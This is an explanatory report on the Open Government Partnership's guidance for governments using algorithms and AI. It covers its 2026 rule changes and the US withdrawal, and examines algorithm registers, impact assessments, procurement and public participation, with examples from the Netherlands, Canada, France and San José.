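# The Open Government Partnership's guidance on AI in government: the Open Gov Guide and the Open Gov Challenge

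## What the Open Government Partnership is and how its AI guidance came about

The Open Government Partnership (OGP) is a voluntary organisation in which governments and civil society groups agree on reforms to make government more transparent, participatory and accountable. Eight governments founded it in 2011 with civil society leaders, and its members now include more than 70 countries and 150 local governments. National members take part by making commitments, which are specific reforms with start and end dates. Officials must draft these with civil society, a process OGP calls co-creation. Some members have used commitments to make their agencies' algorithms more transparent, such as those used to decide welfare claims or flag suspected fraud, and OGP publishes advice on designing such reforms. Most of the advice is in one chapter of a handbook, the Open Gov Guide, and in the digital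 governance part of a campaign for more ambitious reforms, the Open Gov Challenge.

A Steering Committee of governments and civil society figures sets OGP's rules. The Support Unit, its permanent staff, writes the guidance and advises members. The Independent Reporting Mechanism (IRM) reviews what members have promised and done. A panel of outside experts oversees the IRM.

None of these bodies has power over the content of a country's policy. When the United States left the Open Government Partnership (OGP) in January 2026, OGP stressed that participation creates no legal obligations, and members decide whether, how and how far they take part. OGP can set procedural requirements. A national member must keep at least one commitment under way and involve civil society in writing it, and the heaviest penalty for failing to do so is loss of membership.

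OGP writes "We do not create standards" in *Building Accountable Artificial Intelligence in Government*, an article for the India AI Impact Summit. It leaves principles to bodies such as the OECD and UNESCO, and presents itself as the place where countries turn them into disclosure rules, purchasing safeguards, independent oversight and public participation. Its examples include Canada, where agencies must publish an impact assessment before they deploy automated decision-making, and Uruguay, which set up a public oversight body for government AI. However, at its 2025 summit in Vitoria-Gasteiz, Spain, OGP became custodian of a Dutch-led coalition that is to develop international standards for proactive disclosure of government information. An official who wants an agency to disclose its algorithms still cannot cite OGP's guidance as a rule, and has to rely on domestic law or on the commitment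 itself.

### Members, and the American withdrawal

Thailand joined the Open Government Partnership (OGP) in January 2026, following the Maldives, Timor-Leste, Zambia and Benin over the previous two years, according to OGP's *2025-2026 Annual Report* (2026). In the year to March 2026, Israel and the United States withdrew, and OGP permanently suspended Georgia.

The American exit matters most, because the United States was a founder and because no OGP commitment will now cover the algorithms of its federal agencies. The U.S. General Services Administration (2026) gave notice in a letter of 15 January, signed by its administrator, Edward Forst. Forst gave four reasons:

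- **Sovereignty:** no international body or unelected organisation may "dictate policy requirements" to the United States or pass judgment on its elected government.
- **Ideology:** "divisive" agendas, among them racial identity politics, feminism and "climate alarmism", had come to dominate OGP's work.
- **Ineffectiveness:** governments used OGP to project an illusion of reform.
- **Cost:** American taxpayers had contributed more than $5.6 million without significant benefit.

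OGP's chief executive, Aidan Eyakuze, replied on 26 January (Open Government Partnership, 2026). He described OGP as a voluntary, country-led body that has no authority over national policy and prescribes no ideology. He added that independent assessments show many commitments have led to measurable improvements.

OGP's rules support Eyakuze's response to the charge that it dictates policy. But OGP does judge its members. The IRM publishes assessments of their commitments, and OGP names on its website the members that break its procedural rules. A government that objects to outside judgment on principle disagrees with the model itself, and an assurance about sovereignty doesn't resolve that. Eyakuze did not respond to the complaint about cost, and neither letter contains figures on what commitments achieved. The decision was also part of a wider withdrawal by the same administration, which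 had left 66 other international organisations.

American cities and states can still take part. Local governments join OGP under separate rules, and a national government's exit does not end their membership.

### From proposal to review

If a digital ministry wants to publish an algorithm register, a public list of the algorithmic systems that government bodies use, OGP's Participation and Co-Creation Standards govern the drafting. The country needs a standing space, usually a "multistakeholder forum", where officials and civil society meet at least every six months. The forum publishes a timetable at least two weeks before drafting starts, seeks out interested groups and collects their proposals. Afterwards it reports back in writing on how it considered them, which OGP calls a reasoned response. This may be the most useful requirement for a contested reform. For example, if a rights group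 asks for police systems to go on the register and the ministry leaves them off, the forum must explain why.

The ministry then fills in OGP's commitment template, which covers the problem, the proposed solution and the milestones. The Open Government Partnership's *FAQs on the updated Action Framework 2026* (2026) also requires the ministry to name a lead institution and the organisations supporting the reform, give start and end dates one to six years apart, and link to public evidence of co-creation. The country's Point of Contact, the official who deals with OGP, emails the completed template to the Support Unit.

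A commitment submitted through the Point of Contact joins the country's official portfolio, and the IRM can assess it. A parliament or a court may instead send OGP a standalone commitment, which OGP will also publish, but the IRM will not assess it and it does not count towards keeping the country active. A supreme court that wants outside scrutiny of its case-sorting software is therefore better off using the Point of Contact, who cannot veto the substance of the commitment.

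During implementation, the ministry can extend, narrow or drop the commitment if the forum has discussed and agreed to the change. The country reviews all its commitments at least every two years. The ministry may also publish a self-assessment, which gives the IRM evidence. The IRM's own review covers ambition, completion and early results.

The IRM has paused the early part of that review while it redesigns its methods. Plans submitted after 4 February 2026 will not get an Action Plan Review, which examines the design of commitments. The IRM has also stopped writing briefs for countries about to start drafting. It continues to report on results through 2026, and a country can ask it for recommendations. A ministry that doesn't ask could begin work on its register before any independent reviewer has looked at the design.

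### What changed in February 2026

The pause follows from a change in OGP's basic rules, the Action Framework, which the Steering Committee approved on 4 February 2026. Until then, a country wrote a national action plan every two or four years and delivered it by a fixed date. Members complained in consultations that this cycle fitted badly with elections and budgets and that the process had become too procedural (Open Government Partnership, *Updating OGP's Action Framework to be Future Ready and Fit-for-Purpose*, 2026).

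The basic unit is now the individual commitment rather than the plan. A country can still bundle its commitments into a national plan, submit them singly or in batches at any time, or mix the two approaches. This is likely to help with the timing of AI reforms. For example, a ministry about to buy a new benefits system can promise disclosure terms while the contract is still open, without waiting for the next plan.

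OGP also split its compliance review in two. The activity review applies to a national government that has no commitment under way:

| Time without an active commitment | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 12 months | Notice and an offer of help |
| 2 years | Public watch list; no governance roles in OGP without a timetable for resuming activity |
| 3 years | Inactive status; loss of governance roles, voting rights and eligibility for awards |
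| 4 years | Automatic withdrawal of membership |

Every member started with a clean slate, so the first notices cannot go out before 4 February 2027.

The co-creation review covers how members involve civil society. Slips in timing, format or paperwork are "technical concerns", which OGP publishes and offers to help fix. Having no forum, giving no reasoned response, or making no progress on any commitment is a "fundamental concern". A first confirmed finding puts the country under review, a second in a row brings probation, and a third normally ends membership. The February text defines a fundamental concern as failing a whole Standard, but under the July FAQs failing a single minimum requirement is enough. Drafters would be wise to follow the stricter reading until OGP publishes its revised Standards.

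Under the Open Government Partnership's *Updated OGP Action Framework (2026)*, co-creation remains compulsory, national action plans remain valid, and countries halfway through a cycle can carry on. Local members keep their own rules.

### Where the AI guidance came from

OGP built its AI guidance on a survey of what governments had already tried. In August 2021 it published *Algorithmic accountability for the public sector* with the Ada Lovelace Institute and the AI Now Institute, two research institutes that work on the social effects of AI. The researchers compiled more than 40 policies from over 20 national and local governments. They interviewed officials and civil society members in six countries, as well as in Amsterdam and New York City, and held a workshop with the Open Algorithms Network, an OGP-run group of officials working on the same problems. They used "accountability" to mean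 that those who build, buy or use an algorithm must justify it to someone who can impose consequences. They sorted the policies into eight types, most of which reappear in OGP's later advice.

| Type of policy | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Principles and guidelines | Set non-binding norms for agencies | UK Data Ethics Framework |
| Prohibitions and moratoria | Ban or suspend a risky use | Morocco's moratorium on facial recognition |
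| Public transparency | Tells people which systems are in use and how they work | Registers in Amsterdam and Helsinki |
| Impact assessments | Identify possible harms, usually before use | Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making |
| Audits and inspections | Test a system or check its compliance | Netherlands Court of Audit |
| Oversight bodies | Monitor agencies and advise or sanction them | West Midlands Police ethics committee |
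| Hearing and appeal | Let people contest a decision | EU data protection law |
| Procurement conditions | Bind vendors by contract | Amsterdam's standard clauses |

The study found several weaknesses that can keep such policies from working. Most agencies had acted through voluntary measures or executive orders, without legislation. Vague definitions left officials unsure which systems a policy covered, a problem that also hampered New York City's task force on automated decisions. Some laws covered only decisions made without any human involvement, so they missed the many systems that advise officials. Most policies gave the public no formal way to take part in their design or implementation. Impact assessments were supposed to give affected communities a say, but agencies mostly used them as internal checklists and often did not publish them.

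These findings are about implementation. The researchers did not try to establish which policies reduce harm, because most were only two or three years old. They also drew mainly on North America and Europe, which is a drawback for an organisation whose newer members include Benin, Zambia and Timor-Leste.

The Open Government Partnership next gathered evidence on whether transparency makes any difference. On 16 May 2022 it released a new edition of *The Skeptic's Guide to Open Government*, a handbook of research findings for reformers who have to persuade doubters. Its chapter on algorithmic transparency groups the available tools into disclosures (such as registers or published source code), explanations of how a system reaches its decisions, and evaluations (audits and impact assessments). Most of its evidence is about trust. In a 2019 Dutch experiment, a researcher showed people fictional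 automated decisions on a visa application and a suspected welfare fraud. Access to information about the algorithm helped somewhat, but explanations of how it reached its decision did more to raise trust. A study of New York's task force found that disclosing a list of the technologies city agencies used did not increase public trust, probably because residents had no say in whether the agencies should use them at all.

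OGP chose the handbook's topics partly for their "large body of peer-reviewed scholarship on impacts", a standard this topic hardly met. According to the chapter itself, most of the research relies on experiments and invented scenarios. A finding that disclosure raises trust in a fictional decision is weak evidence that it prevents harm in a real one.

*State of the Evidence* (Valderrama, Hermosilla and Garrido, 2023), the review on which the chapter draws, is more cautious still. It maps the literature without grading the quality of each study. It treats transparency as a relationship in which outsiders can obtain information about a system, test it and criticise it, and which has to be maintained as the system changes. It describes transparency as a means to accountability, but not a guarantee of it. The paper is dated May 2023, a year after the chapter, and the Open Government Partnership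 files it under 2021 in its list of resources, so citations of it vary.

OGP turned this material into recommendations in 2023. At its summit in Tallinn on 6 and 7 September, it launched the Open Gov Challenge, a five-year call for bolder reforms in ten areas. These include digital governance, anti-corruption, justice and media freedom, according to ERR News' *OGP Steering Committee declares Tallinn commitment* (2023). OGP also released a new edition of the Open Gov Guide to supply model reforms and examples for each area, as the Open Government Partnership's *Prime Minister of Estonia Welcomes Open Government Leaders to Tallinn* explains. The Guide's AI chapter, in the version published as the Open Government Partnership's *ADM, Algorithms, and AI* (2024), cites both the Skeptic's Guide and the evidence review, and offers reforms for use in action plans and the Challenge.

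At the end of 2026, OGP's current advice on what a commitment should contain is in the Guide's AI chapter and the Challenge's digital governance text, which OGP rewrote in September 2026. The 2021 study and the Skeptic's Guide are background. The current procedure is in the February 2026 Action Framework and in FAQs that OGP last updated in September. OGP has not yet published the revised Standards or a new handbook for national members.

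## Choosing a reform from the Open Gov Guide

The AI chapter in the Open Government Partnership's *Open Gov Guide* (2024) lists 17 reforms that members can adapt into commitments. Many of them concern automated decision-making (ADM) or the data protection authority (DPA), the public regulator for the processing of personal data. OGP labels each reform by difficulty and by the branch of government that would have to act. Foundational reforms put the basics of a policy area in place, often laws and institutions. Intermediate reforms take more coordination, for example between agencies or with the public. Advanced reforms close loopholes that weaken existing work.

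| Group | Reform | Difficulty | Branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundations | Pass a data protection law and create or strengthen a DPA | Foundational | Legislature |
| | Give agencies public guidance on designing and adopting technology | Foundational | Executive |
| | Enable the DPA and other regulators to receive and pursue cases of harm | Foundational | Legislature |
| | Have the DPA report on high-risk activities | Foundational | Legislature |
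| | Authorise the DPA to require impact assessments | Intermediate | Legislature |
| | Publish guidelines for buying AI | Intermediate | Executive |
| | Train officials on ADM | Intermediate | Executive |
| Transparency | Require notice of data breaches | Foundational | Executive |
| | Notify people affected by automated decisions | Foundational | Executive |
| | Require notice and consent for online data processing | Foundational | Executive |
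| | Create an algorithm register | Intermediate | Legislature |
| | Require reports on the legal and ethical basis for using data | Intermediate | Executive |
| | Standardise impact assessments and open them to public scrutiny | Advanced | Legislature |
| Participation | Consult the public on design and pilots | Intermediate | Both |
| Accountability | Create public complaint mechanisms | Intermediate | Legislature (likely) |
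| | Conduct regular independent audits | Intermediate | Both (likely) |
| | Publish enforcement and compliance history | Advanced | Executive (likely) |

The branches marked "likely" follow OGP's labels for similar reforms in the Guide's chapter on asset disclosure.

OGP has edited the web version of the chapter since the 2024 edition. By July 2026, the Open Government Partnership's *Automated Decision-Making, Algorithms, and Artificial Intelligence* had added an example from Kenya and expanded its definition of "advanced" to include particularly ambitious or innovative reforms. It also listed 20 countries and seven local members with commitments on automated decision-making, which drafters can use to quickly find a peer to consult. Drafters who quote the Guide should check their wording against the web page.

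### Where to start

OGP cautions that progress is often not linear, but its labels imply an order. A country first passes a data protection law and gives a regulator powers to investigate. It then adds a register, impact assessments and audits, and finally opens assessments and enforcement records to public scrutiny. Four of the seven foundations depend on the data protection regulator, so a country with a weak one will find much of the list hard to use.

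A country without a DPA has a reason to start with the law, because a register may reveal problems that nobody has the power to investigate. Among the Guide's examples, South Africa's regulator can order an organisation to limit or stop processing personal data, and Nigeria's licenses outside auditors. But legislation is slow, and a ministry can't promise what parliament will do. The executive can carry out four foundational reforms without a DPA: agency guidance, breach notices, notices about automated decisions, and notice and consent online. For example, a ministry could begin telling benefit claimants about automated decisions while a data protection bill is still in parliament.

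A country with a DPA but no register could begin with either the register or impact assessments. The register has the advantage of covering systems already in use, while a rule requiring assessment before deployment would cover only new ones. OGP assigns both reforms to the legislature, but the governments in its leading examples didn't wait for theirs. The Netherlands built its register without a legal duty to publish. In Canada, the privacy regulator doesn't run the impact assessment. The Treasury Board does, as the body that sets management rules for federal agencies.

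A country with both a DPA and a register would gain most from the accountability reforms, which OGP members have rarely tried. The Open Government Partnership's *Digital Governance Fact Sheet* counted 62 digital governance commitments by June 2023. Nearly all involved transparency and about half involved some participation, but almost none involved public accountability. In a sample of under 50, IRM reviewers found that these commitments were completed more often than average but were much less ambitious. Creating a complaints body with power to investigate a register's entries would depart from this pattern, whereas adding more fields to the register would probably continue it.

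Cities usually can't create a data protection authority, but they often buy or build automated decision-making systems themselves. Amsterdam, New York and Nantes disclosed their use of these systems much sooner than their national governments did. OGP suggests that local governments evaluate systems jointly if they lack the capacity to do it alone.

Only one reform has participation as its main purpose, though five others carry a participation label. It calls for consultation during design and pilots, with outreach to vulnerable communities, but does not require an agency to explain what it did with the responses. OGP's rule on reasoned responses doesn't fill that gap, because it applies to the drafting of the commitment, not to the later design of the system. Drafters have to add that duty themselves, along with the method of consultation.

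### What counts as automated decision-making

The Open Government Partnership defines automated decision-making (ADM) as the processing of personal data by digital means, "either without human involvement or in hybrid systems" where algorithms carry out part of the decision-making. Because it includes hybrid systems, the definition covers software that advises officials, which some laws in the 2021 study missed. But it still works poorly in some cases.

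If a police force decides where to patrol using software based only on the number of crimes in each district, the software processes no personal data. It therefore falls outside the definition, even though it affects everyone who lives in a heavily patrolled district. This is odd, because OGP opens the chapter by naming resource allocation as a typical use of ADM.

The Dutch Algorithm Register includes a borderline example, a decision tree that the health inspectorate uses to help prioritise new healthcare providers for supervision. The entry lists a data protection assessment, so the system presumably handles some personal data. If the inspectorate ran the tree on company data alone, the tree would no longer be ADM under OGP's definition, though the consequences for providers and patients would be the same.

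A text generator that summarizes a claimant's file for a caseworker is harder to classify because it processes personal data but may not carry out any part of the decision. The agency can argue that the caseworker decides, and the claimant can reply that choosing which facts the caseworker sees is part of deciding. The claimant has the better argument if caseworkers rely on the summary without reading the file, but the definition doesn't resolve the question.

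An agency's own description of its tools may also be unreliable. Britain's data protection regulator found that many employers called their recruitment software "decision-support" when humans often had no meaningful involvement, according to Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision Making Guidance*.

The UK government uses a different test for its own disclosures. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* covers tools that influence decisions affecting the public or interact with the public directly. A model that scores people for benefit eligibility and a chatbot on a council website are both likely to be in scope, while software that digitises handwritten archives is likely to be out. This test would probably cover the patrol software, but whether it covers the caseworker's summary would remain arguable. A commitment could avoid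 both problems by covering any system that makes, recommends or informs a decision affecting the public, whether or not it uses personal data, and by explicitly including drafting tools.

### The Dutch register

The Dutch government's algorithm register launched in early 2022 and held 109 algorithms by April 2023. By February 2026 it held more than 1,300 from 326 public bodies, according to the summary of that month's webinar in the Open Government Partnership's *Open Algorithms Network*. The Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) shows 1,450 in June.

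The growth shows that hundreds of agencies can describe their systems in a common format without being legally required to. They did so under pressure from members of parliament, who repeatedly passed motions demanding faster progress.

The counts do not show how complete the register is, because there is no total count of government systems. In February 2026, 502 organisations had joined the register, and about a third of them had published nothing. In June, Amsterdam had 69 entries and Utrecht 45, while Maastricht and Dordrecht had joined but had none. A resident of Maastricht can't tell whether the city has no relevant algorithms or just hasn't listed them. A commitment could solve this with little effort by requiring each body to publish its entries or declare that it has nothing to list.

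National ministries also have gaps in their registrations. In 2025 the economic affairs ministry told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, that its organisations had 19 algorithms on the register. Ten came from one agency, and five bodies had none, including the national statistics office and the ministry's core department. The finance ministry told the Tweede Kamer that it planned to register the algorithms of the tax and customs services in 2025, but those of the benefits agency only in 2026. The benefits agency's work was at the centre of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

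The register recorded about 500 impact assessments in February 2026. Of these, 304 were data protection impact assessments, which cover risks from handling personal data. Even if no system had more than one assessment, at least 800 entries had none on record, though some of those systems may be too simple to need one. The count also doesn't measure the quality of the assessments or whether they led agencies to change or drop a system.

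The junior interior minister, E. van Marum, decided against making registration compulsory for the time being, in a letter published as the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). Van Marum argued that agencies were becoming more aware of the issue, that the EU's AI Act had clarified which uses are risky, and that auditable standards would do more to embed good practice. Independent auditors would check agencies against those standards, and each agency's leadership would answer for the results to its elected council or other governing body. Van Marum also asked the government's audit service to test the quality and completeness of the register's entries.

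That request may be more useful to copy than the register's format. A target such as "publish 500 algorithms" rewards agencies for listing easy cases. It would be better to promise to complete an inventory first, then to publish a fixed share of the high-impact systems it lists by a set date, with an outside body checking for omissions.

### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has been in place since 2019. ACUS (2024), a US federal agency that studies administrative procedure, recommends it as a model for its risk-based sliding scale, under which riskier systems face stricter duties. The process works as follows:

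1. Before deploying a system, the agency completes the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a tool that is mandatory for every system the directive covers.
2. The tool calculates the risk and assigns an impact level, from I (lowest) to IV.
3. The level determines what the agency must do about notice, explanation, peer review, staff training and human oversight.
4. The agency publishes the assessment.
5. The agency updates it whenever the system's functions or scope change.

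Suppose a department wants software to recommend which disability claims to refuse. The tool's answer makes a practical difference, as an early draft checklist in the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?* illustrates for staff training:

| Impact level | Training duty in the draft |
|---|---|
| I | None |
| II | Documentation on the system's design and functions |
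| III | Documentation and training courses |
| IV | Documentation, recurring courses and a way to verify completion |

At Level II, the department could give its caseworkers a manual, but at Level III it would also have to put them through courses before they could review and explain the software's recommendations.

Under the 2021 text of the Government of Canada's directive, the department must announce before the decision, in plain language and on every channel where it offers the service, that an automated system will make all or part of the decision. Afterward, it must give the claimant a meaningful explanation of how and why the decision was made. The impact level again determines how much notice and explanation the department must give.

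In February 2026 the Treasury Board was revising the tool to make it easier to use, adapt it to generative AI and allow more flexibility for low-impact systems. Anyone copying the Canadian model should take the questions and duties from the current version. Chile's GobLab Public Algorithms Platform proposes an alternative, an open-source assessment that also sorts systems into four risk levels and recommends specific steps for each project stage.

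### Can an assessment make a harmful system look acceptable?

At the February 2026 session, Marlena Wisniak of the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL) warned that an agency can write an assessment "in a way that obscures negative impacts" and proposes inadequate safeguards. The document then lends legitimacy to a harmful system. In Wisniak's view, assessments depend on the good faith of the people who build and use the system. Canada's sliding scale is vulnerable to this problem because an agency that plays down the risks in its answers may face fewer duties.

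Wisniak did not tell governments to give up on assessments, but argued that a credible one must include measures against the harms it finds and leave open the option of not using the system. ECNL publishes its own guide to assessments, written with the Danish Institute for Human Rights, which advises agencies to assess a system while they are still deciding whether to build it. An assessment done after the contract is signed is unlikely to stop the system.

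Jonathan Macdonald, who directs responsible AI at Canada's Treasury Board Secretariat, stressed the need to assess AI systems repeatedly because they change after launch. Repeated assessment helps with honest mistakes and with systems that drift from their original purpose, but it doesn't help much against an agency that writes misleading answers, since the agency can repeat them in the next assessment.

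A better answer to bad faith is to let outsiders challenge the assessment. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) proposed a review before the agency acquires a system, followed by public disclosure, a comment period and a due process challenge period. Residents and researchers could dispute the agency's account while there is still time to act on it, and the agency would later have to renew the assessment.

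OGP's list splits these elements across two reforms. The intermediate recommendation is to authorise the DPA to require assessments, with public input optional. The advanced recommendation on impact reporting includes the duty to let the public scrutinise assessments and flag irregularities. A drafter who takes Wisniak's objection seriously should combine the two. The commitment should also specify who can refuse deployment, which neither recommendation does.

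### Informing the public and informing the person

A register and a notice to a claimant are both forms of transparency, but they serve different people. Registers, technical documentation and published source code describe a system as a whole, which helps journalists, researchers and regulators look for patterns such as bias against a group. A person who has lost a benefit needs to know that an algorithm played a part, why it produced that result and how to contest it. The Open Algorithms Network's first meeting after its relaunch, in March 2025, was about the need to give affected people this information.

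France requires agencies to tell people when an algorithm has made or supported a decision about a public service, how the agency used it and what rights they have. The full legal notice was too long and expensive to send by text message. The Open Government Partnership's *The Open Algorithms Network is Back!* describes how the government's digital directorate worked with behavioural scientists and plain-language experts on a short message that links to a detailed version online. OGP calls such notices foundational, but the French experience suggests they take more work than the label implies.

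Estonia's Data Tracker lets people log in and see which agencies accessed their data and for what purpose. This helps them spot improper access, but it does not explain an agency's decisions. For example, a claimant could see that the welfare office consulted their tax records and still not know why it refused the claim.

Officials at the meeting discussed the common worry that disclosure lets people game a system or exposes private data. OGP responds that agencies can disclose a lot before creating those risks. The French notices cover when, why and how an agency used a system, but not the specific criteria it applied. Leaving out the criteria protects fraud detection, but someone who doesn't know them may struggle to show that the system applied them wrongly. A commitment on notices should therefore come with a human review by someone who can see the criteria.

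The two kinds of transparency can also support each other. The Public Law Project's *Securing meaningful transparency of public sector AI* (2024) recommends that British agencies mention and link to the national algorithm records wherever people encounter or are affected by an AI tool. People would then learn about the system before the decision, not only afterwards. This would take little extra work in any country that already has a register.

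### How strong the evidence is

OGP says early research shows that transparency, participation and accountability "have a positive effect", but the evidence it links to supports a narrower claim. OGP also acknowledges that more research is needed.

On bias, OGP links to *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial programs that classify gender from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from Africa and Europe. Error rates reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women but were at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. This is strong evidence that outside testing can find bias, but weaker evidence that registers can, because the researchers needed access to working products, not a published description of them. A government that wants to find bias this way should let independent researchers test its systems.

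OGP's evidence on trust comes from the Dutch experiment with fictional decisions, in which explanations raised trust the most. This is a reason to give claimants explanations as well as a register. But trust is a doubtful measure of success, because a persuasive explanation could also raise trust in a bad system.

The Guide's other example is SALER, a system in Valencia, Spain, that flags conflicts of interest in public procurement. The government uses SALER to monitor officials, which is different from making its algorithms open to the public. The Guide gives no figures on what SALER has found, so the example is not proof that either approach works.

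OGP cites no study of complaint bodies, regular government audits or published enforcement records. These reforms may still be the right choice for a country that already discloses its systems, but the case for them rests on reasoning about the limits of disclosure. A commitment to create a complaints body should therefore specify what to measure, such as how many complaints the body receives, how long it takes to resolve them and how many lead an agency to correct a decision or change a system.

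## Designing the reform: participation, purchasing, courts and generative AI

Governments buy much of their AI from private suppliers, so an official usually has to settle the terms of the purchase first. In Johnson et al. (2024), purchasing includes deciding which tools to request, which to reject and how to deploy them. The Guide covers this stage briefly, recommending the publication of guidelines for buying AI. OGP's partners have added more detail, mostly at events held alongside its summits.

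### Buying the system

Connected by Data, a British group that campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI, ran a workshop in Tallinn on 4 September 2023, two days before the OGP summit. It produced three model commitments, which Davies, in *Meeting the digital governance challenge*, published as drafts for anyone to build on:

- Public bodies, especially cities, would set up local groups to oversee technology purchases. Members would include IT staff, other workers, civil society and informed citizens.
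- National governments would write their data and AI strategies with civil society and let the public help oversee the results.
- Governments would map regulators' existing powers over AI and hold a public debate on the terms on which society should accept AI companies. Each regulator would also set up a permanent way to hear from the public, such as a citizens' jury.

The participants wanted oversight that was closer to everyday decisions than registers or one-off opinion research. Their oversight groups would cover all technology, because suppliers add AI to products that governments already use. For example, Microsoft's Copilot could change how officials assess applications without anyone buying a new system.

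The oversight group is the easiest of the three to turn into an OGP commitment, since a city can create one without new national law. It could ask questions, examine major contracts and publish reports, but the draft gives it no power to stop a purchase, so a council could sign a contract despite a critical report. Requiring the council to reply to the report in writing before it signs would give the group some influence without giving unelected members a veto.

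Connected by Data later worked with Participation AI, a team based in Spain, on principles for public participation in AI procurement. They presented a draft to the Open Government Partnership's Open Algorithms Network and tested it with governments and procurement experts in September 2025. Davies (2025) writes in *Washington Workshop* that the aim was to give public authorities practical steps and supporting guidance. The two groups launched the principles, which are their own work and not OGP policy, alongside the Vitoria-Gasteiz summit on 6 October.

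*Making the case for public participation in AI procurement* (Davies, 2025) uses social work as an example. If families say that help came too late, social workers and managers can normally agree to change how they work. Once an AI case-management system sets the workflow, the change may have to go through the supplier's contract. Families and social workers therefore need a say before the purchase. Davies also wants participation to be proportionate. A council doesn't need a public meeting to buy a spam filter, for example. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Who to involve* treats participation as most important where AI directly affects services to residents.

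### How hard it is to undo a purchase

In February 2026 the Open Government Partnership (OGP) warned that AI could become embedded in the state in ways "almost impossible to unwind". It called the next two years a critical window, because once a government buys a system, it depends on the supplier and its officials settle into routines. OGP gave no example of a government that tried to remove a system and failed.

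Two purchasing practices give reason to take the warning seriously. The Federation of American Scientists points out that governments also acquire AI when they renew broader technology contracts. Many American state and local governments adopt contracts that another state has negotiated, which saves time but can lock them all into the same terms.

However, governments can reverse some purchases. *San Diego City Council Cans Surveillance Cams* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that the council dropped surveillance cameras in November 2026. This suggests that "almost impossible" is too strong as a general claim, though it doesn't refute OGP's argument, because cameras are probably easier to give up than a case-management system that holds years of records.

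The Open Contracting Partnership (2026) advises buyers to write contracts that require open interfaces that other software can connect to, full access to their data, and help with moving to a new system. An agency has the most power to get these terms before it signs, which is the main reason to act early. A government with existing systems has another chance at renewal, so a commitment should cover renewals as well as new contracts.

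### Participation that can change a decision

At the Vitoria-Gasteiz summit, Connected by Data and Spain's IE University hosted a session on participatory AI governance, with opening speakers from Ecuador, Spain, Senegal and the UK. In *Participatory Governance of AI*, Davies reports a concern raised there that participation may not be genuine if the organisers have already assumed that AI is the answer. People need to be able to reject a system, not just suggest improvements. In one example, consultation with children and teachers steered policy towards tools that support teachers over tools for students. Yet in a straw poll, many attendees felt unable to influence how AI is shaping society. Benefit claimants are unlikely to feel more able to do so than people inside the OGP community.

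ECNL's *From Estonia with Tech* describes another session, held at the 2023 summit, on who is accountable for public-sector algorithms. The Open Government Partnership's *2025 OGP Global Summit Agenda* lists sessions on algorithmic transparency and the sustainability of AI infrastructure.

The Open Algorithms Network discussed participation again in June 2026, and the Open Government Partnership's *Public Webinars* summarises its conclusions. OGP recommends a repeatable method in which an agency identifies the system, researches its known risks, works out whom it could harm, and reaches those people through community organisations they trust. The agency should then show participants what changed because of their input, which the Guide's recommendation on consultation does not require.

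The main example was San José, California, where the city tested cameras on municipal vehicles:

1. In July 2023 the city council told staff to test whether object-detection software could automate enforcement of a 72-hour parking limit.
2. The city mounted cameras on a vehicle that drove periodically through one council district. Companies used the images to train software to detect potholes, blocked bike lanes and illegal dumping, but also tents and vehicles that people lived in.
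3. The city's privacy office worked with Data & Society, an American research institute, to consult community organisations before any wider use. Many of the residents who raised concerns worked for immigrant rights, and the city contacted homelessness organisations directly. Residents feared that the city would use the system to punish homeless people instead of helping them find housing.
4. During the consultation, *The Guardian* reported on the pilot on its front page, and the public reaction was fierce.
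5. The city removed lived-in vehicles and encampments from the pilot and focused on road safety, which residents had named as a priority in the consultation.

OGP's summary credits community members with redirecting the project. In *The Uses and Limits of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, however, Young and Kneese (2025) write that the press article raised many of the same concerns as residents but did more to make the city respond. Meg Young also spoke at OGP's session. The consultation did give the city a better use for the cameras.

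City staff told Young and Kneese that a public assessment, or earlier publication, could have addressed some of the concerns in the article. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Methods Lab* similarly concludes from pilots in San José, South Africa and San Francisco that findings have influence when news coverage or a policy mandate backs them. An OGP commitment can provide that mandate by setting a date for publishing the findings and requiring the council to respond to them before it approves wider use.

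The later results measure the software's accuracy and don't show whether the consultation worked. Thorpe (2025), in *San José reports 97 percent pothole detection in AI pilot*, gives rates of 97% for potholes and 88% for illegal dumping. A better test would be whether the city kept its promises about how it uses the images. The City of San José's *Data Usage Protocols & Public Comment* forbids active monitoring for law enforcement but lets police request stored footage. Residents who worried about punishment would want to know about that exception, so a consultation should cover who else can obtain the data.

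Officials who want to run a similar process can use Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), which has scripts, consent forms and slides for two sessions, one introducing AI and the other collecting residents' hopes and concerns. In its pilots, the institute found that people don't need technical expertise to challenge a system's purpose.

The June session also covered projects that went beyond a single system. Scotland's government asked children aged 8 to 12 about AI and published their calls to action. In Nigeria, a group convened by the government and civil society wrote a toolkit that lets communities help set the criteria for judging government technology. The Nigerian approach gives participants more direct influence than the Scottish one if agencies use those criteria when deciding what to buy.

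### Courts and local governments

The Open Government Partnership's *Justice and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2025 brief, applies OGP's advice to courts. It recommends that justice institutions:

- disclose when and how they use AI, including for administration and advice;
- publish a register of the criteria behind automated decisions and name the people and offices responsible;
- keep non-digital ways to reach the courts, make AI tools easy to use, and fund legal aid and other intermediaries;
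- spend the time and money that AI saves on backlogs and complex cases;
- create an independent, well-resourced body to monitor purchases and results, hear complaints, investigate unfair decisions and refer cases for legal action.

Publishing the criteria, which the French notices leave out, would give litigants something specific to challenge. The oversight body is harder to design. The brief does not explain how it could investigate an unfair decision without interfering with judges' independence. One option is to let it investigate the software and how the court uses it, but leave review of the ruling to the ordinary appeal process.

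Local officials have written their own guidance. In a 2025 paper, Rodas Gaiter, Meder and colleagues set out what they learned at a workshop in Buenos Aires with representatives of Austin, Bogotá, Paris, Plateau State in Nigeria, and Scotland. OGP organised the exchange, but the paper does not represent the official views of the participating institutions.

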